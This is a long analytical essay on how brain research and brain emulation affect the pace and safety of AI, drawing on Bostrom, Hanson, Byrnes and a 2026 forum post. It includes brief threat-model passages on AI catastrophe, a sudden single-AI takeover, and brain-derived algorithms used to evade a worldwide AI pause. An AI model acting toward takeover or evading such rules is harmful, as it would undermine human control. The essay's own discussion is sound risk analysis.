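### Comparison with computing power and algorithms

In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. It also estimated that better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, efficiency improves about 2.8-fold a year. If computing power grows 4.5-fold a year, the combined effect is equivalent to increasing computing power about 12.6-fold a year (4.5 × 2.8).

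These rates give a way to convert a better design into time:

years brought forward = ln(saving) / ln(12.6)

Here the saving is the factor by which the new design reduces the computing power needed, and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Saving from a new design | Time brought forward |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months |
| 10 times | 11 months |
| 100 times | 22 months |

So even a design from brain research that made training ten times as efficient would bring AI forward by less than a year at these rates, and by less still if someone else would soon have found it. The effect would be larger if computing power grew more slowly. The formula also doesn't cover a design that does something larger models can't do at all, which is what Flourish and Astera hope to find.

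The 2026 memo reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It suggests that neuroscience might deserve 20% of the credit for AI's advances over the field's whole history, about 5% over the past 15 years and almost none over the past five. It also compares spending, putting AI research and development at $100–200 billion a year and the relevant basic neuroscience at $2–4 billion. If neuroscience contributed far more to AI than its share of spending, AI companies would be making a huge mistake by not funding more of it. The memo's average estimate is that neuroscience speeds up AI by 3%, or 11 days for each year of progress, though its single most likely figure is zero.

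These figures are guesses, and the argument from spending is weak. Companies often underinvest in basic research, because the benefits take decades to arrive and competitors can use the results. The estimate based on credit overstates the effect of brain research, because it treats a share of the credit as a share of the time saved, although others would have found most of these ideas within a few years.

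The evidence suggests that brain research brought some early AI methods forward by several years. It probably brought the powerful systems of the 2020s forward by much less, perhaps a few months to a couple of years. There is a small chance that it brought them forward by much more, if neural networks would otherwise have had too few supporters. Since 2012, brain research has probably had almost no effect on the timing of AI.

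### Could future brain research matter more?

The past may be a poor guide if AI developers run out of ways to improve their current designs. Brains still learn from far less data than language models and use far less power. The memo considers a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience supplies a missing insight that saves five years. The average gain would be one year per decade, which the writer calls generous. Saving the full five years depends on nobody else finding the insight sooner. If AI developers would have found it one year later, the average gain falls to about ten weeks per decade.

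Whole brain emulation, the most ambitious way to learn from the brain, is a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal workings closely enough to behave as it does. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish this from a simulation, which only has to match the brain's outputs. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would recall the memory or report that there was none.

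Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to simulating a human brain. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120th of normal speed and covered about five minutes of brain activity. But the team had to guess the connections from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron only about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

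Zanichelli and colleagues describe current brain models as "severely data-constrained". Researchers can record about a million neurons at once in a mouse, roughly 20 times a second, which gives 20 million measurements a second. Recording all 70 million of the mouse's neurons 200 times a second would give 14 billion, or 700 times as many. No method has yet captured every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal, including a worm with about 300, which is hard to record because it twists and swings its head while it crawls.

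Wiring maps are advancing faster. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a mouse connectome would cost about $1 billion at $10 per neuron, as would a human connectome at one cent per neuron. Proofreading alone still costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents, because people have to correct the tracing software's mistakes.

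AI is already reducing that cost. Google's PATHFINDER, a program trained on thousands of human-checked neurons, assesses whether two fragments would look like a real neuron if joined. Schons reports that it cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. In 2023, Wellcome estimated that proofreading a mouse brain would cost $7–21 billion. Schons now thinks the first complete mouse connectome could cost between $100 million and a few hundred million dollars.

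A wiring map doesn't show how strongly each synapse acts or how each cell responds, and researchers can't yet work these out reliably from the wiring. Nor does a single map show how the connections change as the animal learns. The methods that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue, so researchers can't use them to examine the same synapses before and after learning. Most emulation models therefore keep their connection strengths fixed, which limits their value to AI because developers would most like to copy the brain's ability to learn from few examples.

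### Two models of the fly brain

Two models published in 2024 show how much researchers can learn from a connectome, a map of a brain's wiring. Philip Shiu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, modelled the whole brain of an adult fruit fly. They gave every neuron the same simple spiking rule and used the connectome to set which neurons connect and whether each connection excites or inhibits. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to neurons that control feeding in real flies. The model also reproduced part of a grooming circuit.

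Schons points out that most of the virtual brain was inactive during the feeding test, and that the model didn't fly, socialise or learn. The result shows that wiring alone can predict a simple, largely innate response.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues used deep learning to estimate the properties of cells and synapses that the fly's wiring map left out. They built an artificial network with the connections of the fly's motion-detecting system, which has 64 cell types, and adjusted the unknown properties until the network could detect motion in videos. Its activity agreed with the results of 26 earlier experiments, even though they hadn't trained it on recordings from flies.

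This method could reduce the need for recordings, but only if researchers already know what a circuit does. They had good reason to think that the fly cells detect motion, but it would be much harder to choose the right training task for a part of the human cortex involved in planning. The fly model is another case of neuroscience borrowing from AI, since its designers trained it by backpropagation.

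### AI's help to neuroscience

AI helps neuroscientists with much more than tracing neurons. Mineault wrote in *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (August 2026) that they have better maps, tools and models because they could "ride the wave" of progress in AI. Some now use large networks that predict how neurons will respond, like the one trained on mouse recordings. These networks can do so without anyone knowing why the neurons respond that way, and The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists are divided over whether such models will help them understand the brain.

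AI's help with brain research could bring ideas from neuroscience into AI sooner, but it will probably speed up AI development more. An AI system that can find a useful principle in brain recordings could also search for better AI designs directly and test thousands of them on a computer. Neuroscientists still have to raise animals, prepare tissue and run microscopes. Schons expects AI to help greatly with some steps but doubts that it will shorten the whole process as much, because dozens of steps depend on one another and many involve handling tissue.

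### Can emulation arrive before superintelligence?

Schons thinks a well-tested emulation of a small animal, such as a fruit fly or a young zebrafish, could arrive in three to eight years. If that succeeds, his optimistic estimate is a mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute gives much the same dates, but one of its researchers co-wrote the 2025 report with Schons, so this is not independent support. These emulations would be generic, built from many animals or people, and would not preserve one person's memories.

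The memo's writer expects AI that matches people at most intellectual work within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, so emulation of a human brain would come too late to shape how that AI is built. Superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, might follow soon afterwards and speed up brain research enormously. Even then, the writer thinks a human emulation would take at least six months and more likely over a year. Preparing the tissue takes several weeks, neurons grown for experiments on how synapses change need one to three months to mature, and scientists would want to test the whole method on a mouse before destroying a human brain to scan it.

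The memo estimates that spending a further $100 million on emulation before advanced AI arrives would bring the first human emulation forward by about a week and AI itself by about a day. The gain for emulation is small because advanced AI would soon redo most of the work. Both figures depend on rough guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of several hundred to change which technology arrives first.

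The order in which advanced AI and brain emulation arrive could change if governments halted AI development for many years, or if AI progress stalled while funding for brain mapping grew sharply. AI developers could also use partial knowledge of the brain long before anyone finishes an emulation. For example, researchers might find a rule for how synapses change during learning by studying a fish or a mouse, and an AI company could try it in an artificial network within weeks.

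## Whether the spillovers make AI more or less dangerous

An AI company that copied a learning rule from a mouse's brain might get a system that learns much faster but lacks the instincts that lead a mouse to care for its young. People who study the risks of AI worried about this kind of partial copying long before today's language models. They came to this worry through the more hopeful idea that copying a whole human brain might be the safest way to build an intelligent machine.

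### The hope for a safer route

Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (2011) reported an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The vast majority thought whole brain emulation would be a safer way to reach human-level AI. According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), an emulation would be "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains".

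The philosopher Nick Bostrom was less sure. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* considers three possible benefits of emulation. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarises them with his objections:

- People have long experience of how human minds perform. But they know much less about how a modified emulation would behave, and engineers could design other kinds of AI to be easy to understand.
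- An emulation would inherit human values. But this may require a more accurate copy than one that merely does useful work, and humans are often not very nice.
- The transition might be slower, which could make it easier to keep control. But a slow transition also makes it more likely that several powerful groups end up competing, which Bostrom thought was probably bad.

Research on drugs and sleep supports the worry about accuracy. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 memo estimating neuroscience's effect on the pace of AI, points out that people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The rules by which synapses change over hours and days seem more delicate. Antidepressants alter how people process emotions, and lack of sleep badly impairs memory. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore talk like the original person at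 first, then drift in mood and personality as if it had been on a drug for years.

Emulations could also do AI research, so someone would probably still build a more capable AI later. Suppose AI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe if it comes first, and a transition to emulations carries a 10% risk. Emulations would then have to cut the later AI risk to about 22% to keep the total at 30%, since 1 − 0.90 × 0.78 is about 0.30. Bostrom thought emulations might well reduce the later risk, because they would be closer to the AI in speed and ability than ordinary people are, but he was unsure whether the total risk would fall.

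### Neuromorphic AI and the 2011 workshop

Bostrom also worried about what the technology would produce before it could copy a human mind faithfully. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he predicted that it would first produce a crude, distorted version. Even before that, he wrote, the effort would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI", which copies some of the brain's working principles without copying any particular brain.

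He considered neuromorphic AI less safe than either alternative. It would lack the compassion and other safeguards of a complete human brain. It would also be messier than an AI designed from scratch, so it would be harder to give it a chosen goal or prove anything about its behaviour.

The comparison with designed AI is much less persuasive than it was in 2014, because engineers don't understand today's leading systems well and can't read their goals from the design. A neuromorphic system might still be worse, because language models at least learn from text in which people explain what they value.

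A two-day workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit considered whether anyone should speed up emulation research. The participants tentatively concluded that humanity should not, even though they put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14% if AI built from scratch came first. They thought that neuromorphic AI was likely to arrive before emulation. They also thought that a push for emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare, and this concern decided an otherwise close question.

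This conclusion is compatible with the 2009 poll, because an emulation may be safer to have even if trying to build one makes the world more dangerous.

Some readers of the workshop's report doubted that neuromorphic AI would come first. One argued that engineers can't learn how to build a mind from a good model of a neuron, any more than they can from a good transistor. Another replied that evolution has already adapted neurons for intelligence, and that engineers could study the brain as a working example of how to connect them. The first reader's argument has held up fairly well so far, since decades of good neuron models have not produced a competitive AI.

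The economist Robin Hanson reached the opposite view from the workshop's. In *Hurry Or Delay Ems?* (2011), he argued that emulations would cause the least disruption if computing power arrived last, and the most if models of brain cells did. If computers are already cheap when the cell models start to work, huge numbers of emulations could appear almost at once. He therefore wanted to speed up cell modelling most and brain scanning less, and perhaps to delay faster computers. But a good model of how brain cells learn is also what an AI developer would most like to copy. Hanson gave this little weight because he thought a sudden takeover by a single AI was unlikely.

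These arguments are examples of differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The order in which technologies arrive matters as well as the speed. For example, a vaccine is more useful before an epidemic than after it, even if both come ten years early.

Faster progress in AI has since revived interest in emulation. Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) describes the hope that a big push on neurotechnology could produce software based on human minds before dangerous AI exists. *Whole brain emulation*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, is more cautious. It suggests that such work could be extremely valuable if other kinds of AI look very risky and the research makes it substantially more likely that emulation comes first. The second condition is hard to meet because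 emulation of a human brain is probably decades away.

### The argument from partial emulations

In a 2026 forum post, an alignment researcher developed Bostrom's worry into a general case against emulation research. The writer agrees that a true human emulation would be very helpful, because it could improve its own intelligence and then help to prevent a catastrophe. The danger comes from everything that researchers would learn before they got there:

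1. A faithful emulation has to reproduce many things, including the wiring, the behaviour of each type of cell, and the slow changes through which a brain learns.
2. Some of these are much harder to measure than others, so researchers will master the easy ones years before the hard ones.
3. They will therefore be able to make partial brain emulations long before a whole one. An accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count, and so would the knowledge needed to build it.
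4. AI developers can copy such a part many times, connect the copies and train the result. They need it to be capable, but it doesn't have to be human.
5. The benefit for safety comes only at the end, when the emulation is close enough to a person to share a person's values.

On this view, a project that solves between 5% and 95% of the problem does harm, and most projects that make progress will end up in that range.

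Invented numbers can illustrate the argument. Suppose a project has a 5% chance of full success, which would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points overall, and a 60% chance of partial success, which would add 1 point. Otherwise it achieves nothing. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points and the expected harm is 0.60 × 1 = 0.6 points, so the project slightly increases the expected risk. If the chances of full and partial success were 7% and 58%, the benefit would be 0.7 points and the harm 0.58, and the project would be worth doing. Nobody can tell a 5% chance from a 7% chance decades in advance, so the case against emulation depends on full success being very unlikely or partial success being very harmful.

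The writer thinks that machine learning makes the problem worse. If researchers can't measure part of a brain, they can train an artificial network to fill the gap. The designers of the 2024 model of fly motion detection did this for the properties of its cells. But it is much easier to find a substitute that works than one that works the way the human brain does, so each substitute makes the model more capable but does little to make its values human.

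The writer doubts that a project could avoid the danger by keeping its findings secret until it had finished, because the work would take many people many years. Another suggestion is to copy only the brain's fast electrical signals and leave out the slow processes of learning. That would give AI developers less to use, but the copy would stay faithful only for seconds or minutes, and language models can already do much of what it could do.

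One commenter suggested that short-lived copies might still be useful if many worked together and passed results to one another. The writer was sceptical of copies that last 30 minutes, found five to ten hours plausible, and thought a month would probably be enough. But a person learns a lot in a month, and a copy that could do the same would need the brain's learning rules, which the plan was supposed to leave out.

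Another commenter objected that AI companies are progressing quickly anyway, so a leak from emulation research would hardly matter. The writer replied that the plan only makes sense if an emulation can do something important that AI can't, and that this ability would then exist in a computer before the emulation was complete, where others could take it. This is a good answer to people who want an emulation for its intelligence, but a weaker one to people who want an emulation because they would trust it, since a partial copy might not offer AI developers anything new.

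The writer thinks there have been few transfers from neuroscience to AI because neuroscience hasn't progressed very far. The argument therefore doesn't rest on past transfers, which makes it hard to check against history. The eight cases show that AI developers readily try ideas from the brain, but also that other routes usually led to the same results within a few years.

The post's writer objects to projects whose goal requires dangerous partial emulations, not to brain research in general, and considers ordinary neuroscience fairly unlikely to produce such emulations any time soon. The writer also accepts that a race to finish an emulation might make sense if a company such as Flourish had already found the brain's main algorithms, because the project would then have little left to reveal.

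### Learning algorithms and innate drives

Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who proposed studying innate drives, thinks the part of the brain people study matters more than whether they are working towards an emulation. He divides the brain into two parts. One part, made up of the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum (a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement), runs large learning algorithms. The other, made up of the much smaller hypothalamus and brainstem deep in the brain, contains innate circuits for hunger, fear and, he thinks, the roots of social feelings such as compassion.

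In reinforcement learning terms, the learning part of the brain learns how to get rewards, while the innate part determines what is rewarding. Byrnes wants scientists to understand the innate part first, ideally long before the learning part. If they understood the cortex first, developers could build powerful systems that learn like people but would not know how to make them care about anyone.

He also argues that the two kinds of knowledge have different effects on AI capabilities. A program rewarded only for winning can become excellent at Go, so developers don't need to know how a brain produces kindness. Most of them ignore the question, and they could reach superintelligence without answering it. Research on innate drives therefore contributes to safety in a way that ordinary AI progress would not, and it does little to make systems more capable.

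Byrnes says that nearly all the best neuroscience researchers with a talent for algorithms study the brain's learning parts rather than its innate part. He estimates that laboratories carefully describe about ten of the innate part's few thousand groups of neurons each year, and at that rate 3,000 groups would take 300 years.

This is why he supports connectomics, the mapping of brain wiring. A connectome of an adult's cortex mostly shows the results of learning, and no one could tell from a list of the 2,578 weights in the zip code reader that backpropagation had set them. The cortex is also fairly uniform, so scientists can learn most of what wiring shows about its learning rules from small samples, and they already have a detailed map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. Each innate circuit, by contrast, has its own layout for its own job, so a map of the whole brain would reveal far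 more new information about these circuits.

Byrnes accepts that a wiring diagram would not be enough. Researchers would also need to know which chemical signals each cell sends and receives, and to run follow-up experiments. He sees the diagram as a way to find out which groups of cells deserve that effort. He would prefer a diagram of a human brain, because human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees.

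Timing is a more serious weakness. In 2023 Byrnes wrote that it was "not crazy" to hope for a connectome of a whole primate brain in the 2020s and a human one in the 2030s. A software engineer who had worked on the fly connectome replied that even a mouse connectome would take about a decade, and that this was somewhat optimistic. By 2026 Byrnes was suggesting 2040 for a basic human map, or 2050 or later if money was short or the technology proved difficult. Researchers would then need years to interpret it. He also thinks it slightly more likely than not that superintelligence will arrive within 20 years, so by his own estimates the human map could easily come too late. A mouse connectome could be ready sooner, but researchers would learn less from it about human compassion.

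### Where the two sides disagree

In the comments under the 2026 post, Byrnes and its writer agreed that they expect projects aiming at a full human emulation to produce dangerous knowledge first. The writer also conceded that the argument does not mainly concern projects that only map wiring. They disagree about whether to accept a small risk of speeding up AI in return for progress on alignment.

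The writer distrusted such trade-offs, arguing that many people had said they would accept slightly faster AI for much better safety, and that the results had been bad. Because funders couldn't tell in advance which projects would go wrong, the writer wanted a strong presumption against even persuasive proposals. Byrnes called this an overreaction. He agreed that the standard should be high, but thought each argument still had to be examined, because a rule against any risk of speeding up AI would forbid nearly all published work on alignment.

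They also differ on whether Byrnes's research could succeed. The writer suspects the research is safe only because it avoids the hardest questions about intelligence, such as whether a mind keeps its values as it learns and changes itself. Byrnes answered that nobody demands a guarantee of stable values from the next generation of humans. People try to raise children with good characters and accept that they can't foresee every decision. The writer replied that children inherit human values by being human, while an AI built from scratch does not. This is a real weakness in the analogy, but it is also a reason to find out how the brain produces those values.

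A simple formula shows how much depends on these judgements:

change in risk = *q* × *y* × *c* − *p* × *b*

The chance that a mapping project speeds up AI is *q*, the number of years it saves AI developers if it does is *y*, and the extra risk of catastrophe from each lost year of preparation is *c*. The chance that the map is ready in time to help with alignment is *p*, and the amount it would then reduce the risk is *b*. The numbers below only illustrate the kinds of assumption each side makes, and neither Byrnes nor the post's writer proposed them. Risks are in percentage points.

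| | Hopeful about mapping | Worried about mapping | Both effects tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the map is ready in time (*p*) | 40% | 40% | 2% |
| Reduction in risk if it is (*b*) | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Expected benefit | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Chance it speeds up AI (*q*) | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| Years saved if it does (*y*) | 1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Extra risk per lost year (*c*) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected harm | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.005 |
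| Change in risk | −0.15 | +0.38 | −0.005 |

In the hopeful case, the benefit and harm would be equal if the chance of speeding up AI were 20% instead of 5%. The harm would outweigh the benefit if the map were only a tenth as useful for alignment, because the benefit would fall to 0.02 points while the harm stayed at 0.05. Someone could therefore agree with everything Byrnes believes about capabilities and still oppose the project because they doubt it would help with alignment.

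How much risk a lost year adds is also disputed. Most people in this debate think more time would be used well. Anyone who, like Hanson, thinks a sudden AI takeover is unlikely might put the added risk close to zero, in which case almost any benefit would justify the project.

### The case that it hardly matters

The last column of the table represents people who think AI will reach human-level intelligence first by other means. In January 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, surveyed 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence, who were divided between emulation, brain-inspired AI and wholly artificial designs. Forecasters now mostly discount emulation. In *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, 434 people together give it a 1% chance of being the first route to human-level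 digital intelligence. A related forecast puts the first full emulation of a human brain in 2073, with a range of 2042 to 2207.

The 2026 memo agrees with them and adds that emulations would be too expensive to compete. Each would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, costing $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and would think at most about five times as fast as a person. The memo roughly estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before advanced AI arrives would reduce the risk of catastrophe by about three chances in a million, or 0.003 percentage points per billion dollars.

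Nearly all of that tiny benefit comes from one scenario, in which governments agree to a worldwide pause in AI development that lasts long enough for emulation to mature. The same pause would also increase the harm. Companies could not simply build bigger models, so an algorithm from the brain that worked on modest hardware would be far more valuable to anyone who wanted to evade the rules. The post raises the concern that emulation research would act as covert AI research during such a pause. Whether the overall effect is good or bad therefore matters most if a long pause happens, and very little if AI continues at its present pace.

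The spillovers so far seem to have had little effect on how dangerous AI is. Brain research has probably had almost no effect on the timing of AI since 2012, so it probably hasn't added much danger by reducing the time to prepare. It has also contributed a little to safety, mainly through interpretability. *Digital people could make AI safer* sceptically mentions another possible benefit, that neuroscience might help people build more humanlike AI.

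### What funders can do

A general slowdown of brain research would be a very expensive way to reduce such a small risk. Brain disorders cost US health care $1.5 trillion a year. If a year's delay held back treatments that would have cut that by 1%, the loss would be $15 billion, about 35 times the BRAIN Initiative's budget for 2026, and patients would suffer for longer. Even the 2026 post doesn't favour a general slowdown, and objects only to work that makes the brain's algorithms noticeably easier to copy.

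Funders could instead choose between topics. After the 2011 workshop, one reader suggested looking for the parts of emulation research that would help neuromorphic AI least. Funders could start with Byrnes's division of the brain.

| Research | Likely help to AI capabilities | Likely help to alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits for innate drives | Little | Substantial according to Byrnes, slight according to the post's writer |
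| Wiring of the whole cortex | Little beyond existing samples, though human cortex may hold surprises | Little by itself |
| How synapses change during learning | Potentially large | Little, unless it leads to a faithful emulation |
| Tools for scanning and tracing any neuron | Depends on who uses them | Depends on who uses them |

The table also shows the limits of this approach. Research on how synapses change could be the most useful to AI developers, but it is also central to understanding memory loss, so a medical funder has good reason to pay for it. Tools are hard to direct toward one area of research. Schons describes protein barcodes from the nonprofit E11 Bio that make each neuron light up in its own colour, so software can follow it more easily. The same barcodes would help a laboratory trace neurons in the hypothalamus or the cortex.

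Adding money for neglected work is easier than taking it away from established fields. Much of the detailed research on the hypothalamus concerns hunger, because hunger matters for obesity. A funder following Byrnes's advice could extend that research to parental care, loneliness and cooperation. These also matter for depression and autism, so the work would have medical value even if Byrnes is wrong about AI.

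Restricting publication is less promising. The post's writer thinks that publishing a mammal's connectome would probably make partial emulations easier to build. But these maps are useful to medicine largely because the data are open, and since 2023 the NIH has required the researchers it funds to plan how they will share their data. A narrower restriction might work better. A laboratory that found a learning rule that clearly improved an artificial network could consult its funder before releasing the code, while still publishing its recordings. Such discoveries have been rare, so the restriction would seldom apply.

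### Rules for NeuroAI

Existing rules were not written for these risks. Colorado and California passed laws in 2024 to protect data collected from people's nervous systems, and in November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a global standard on the ethics of neurotechnology. Both focus on the people whose brains are studied. US policy on research that could be misused concentrates on dangerous germs and toxins. None of these measures requires anyone to consider whether a finding about the cortex could lead to more powerful AI.

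Some AI laws could also fail to cover powerful brain-inspired models, because they use computing power to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. If a brain-inspired design were 100 times as efficient, a developer could reach the same ability with 10²³. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold on other grounds, such as their abilities, but it would first have to know about them. If brain-inspired designs start to succeed, testing what a system can do would therefore be a better way to decide which models need scrutiny than measuring computing power.

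The post goes further and expresses hope that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could discourage research on new AI algorithms for a long time. Byrnes doubts that this could work. Governments struggle to control ideas that a few people can test on small computers. The United States restricted exports of encryption software in the 1990s, but the software spread anyway, and in one case a federal court found the restrictions unconstitutional. Byrnes adds that many researchers looking for a successor to language models sincerely believe their work will make AI safer, and describe it that way to funders.

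That last warning applies to NeuroAI, whose supporters often promise safety and capability together. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN NeuroAI Workshop Summary* describes a November 2024 meeting on how the field could lead to "safer, more secure, and efficient computing technologies for health". The Initiative's *Bridging Brains and AI* says the discussions may inform the programme's research priorities, which gives the programme a chance to separate the two aims. It could ask applicants who claim a safety benefit to name the failure their work would prevent and explain why the same result would not mainly make AI more powerful. Interpretability projects could answer easily, unlike a project to make robots learn faster.

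### China's programme

American restraint would also have limited reach. In 2020 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported that China had been trying to combine AI with brain science since 2016, as a major part of its plans for the next generation of AI. China's work covered brain-inspired AI, connectomics and brain-computer interfaces, which let people control machines with signals from their brains. CSET recommended that the US government set up a unit to monitor foreign science through public sources.

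The China Brain Project began funding research on a large scale in 2021, with about 5 billion yuan (roughly $750 million) planned for its first five years. It aims to understand how the brain produces thought, treat brain disorders, and develop brain-inspired computing. Through this last aim, the project is meant to contribute to AI more than the mostly medical BRAIN Initiative is.

Recent policy has focused on brain-computer interfaces. In 2025 seven Chinese government bodies published a joint plan that calls for technical breakthroughs by 2027 and two or three globally influential companies by 2030. That October, the Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan listed the interfaces among the industries the party wants to drive future growth. Most near-term uses of the interfaces are medical, such as helping paralysed people move or communicate, but the brain recordings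 they produce could also become training data for AI.

Chinese researchers have also built large brain-inspired systems. In August 2025 Zhejiang University announced Darwin Monkey, a computer with more than 2 billion artificial spiking neurons, and the SpikingBrain language models followed a month later. Neither has displaced ordinary designs, and China's most successful models, including those of DeepSeek and Alibaba, are transformers that run on conventional AI chips. This is further evidence that state support for brain-inspired AI does not quickly change what leading developers use, so fear of a Chinese breakthrough is a poor reason for other governments to race.

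If one government stopped funding research on how the cortex learns, much of it would continue elsewhere, because laboratories in China, Europe and the United States all study the subject, and Flourish and Astera have private money for it. Few groups in any country map the circuits behind social instincts, so a new grant for that research would be more likely to pay for work that nobody else would do.
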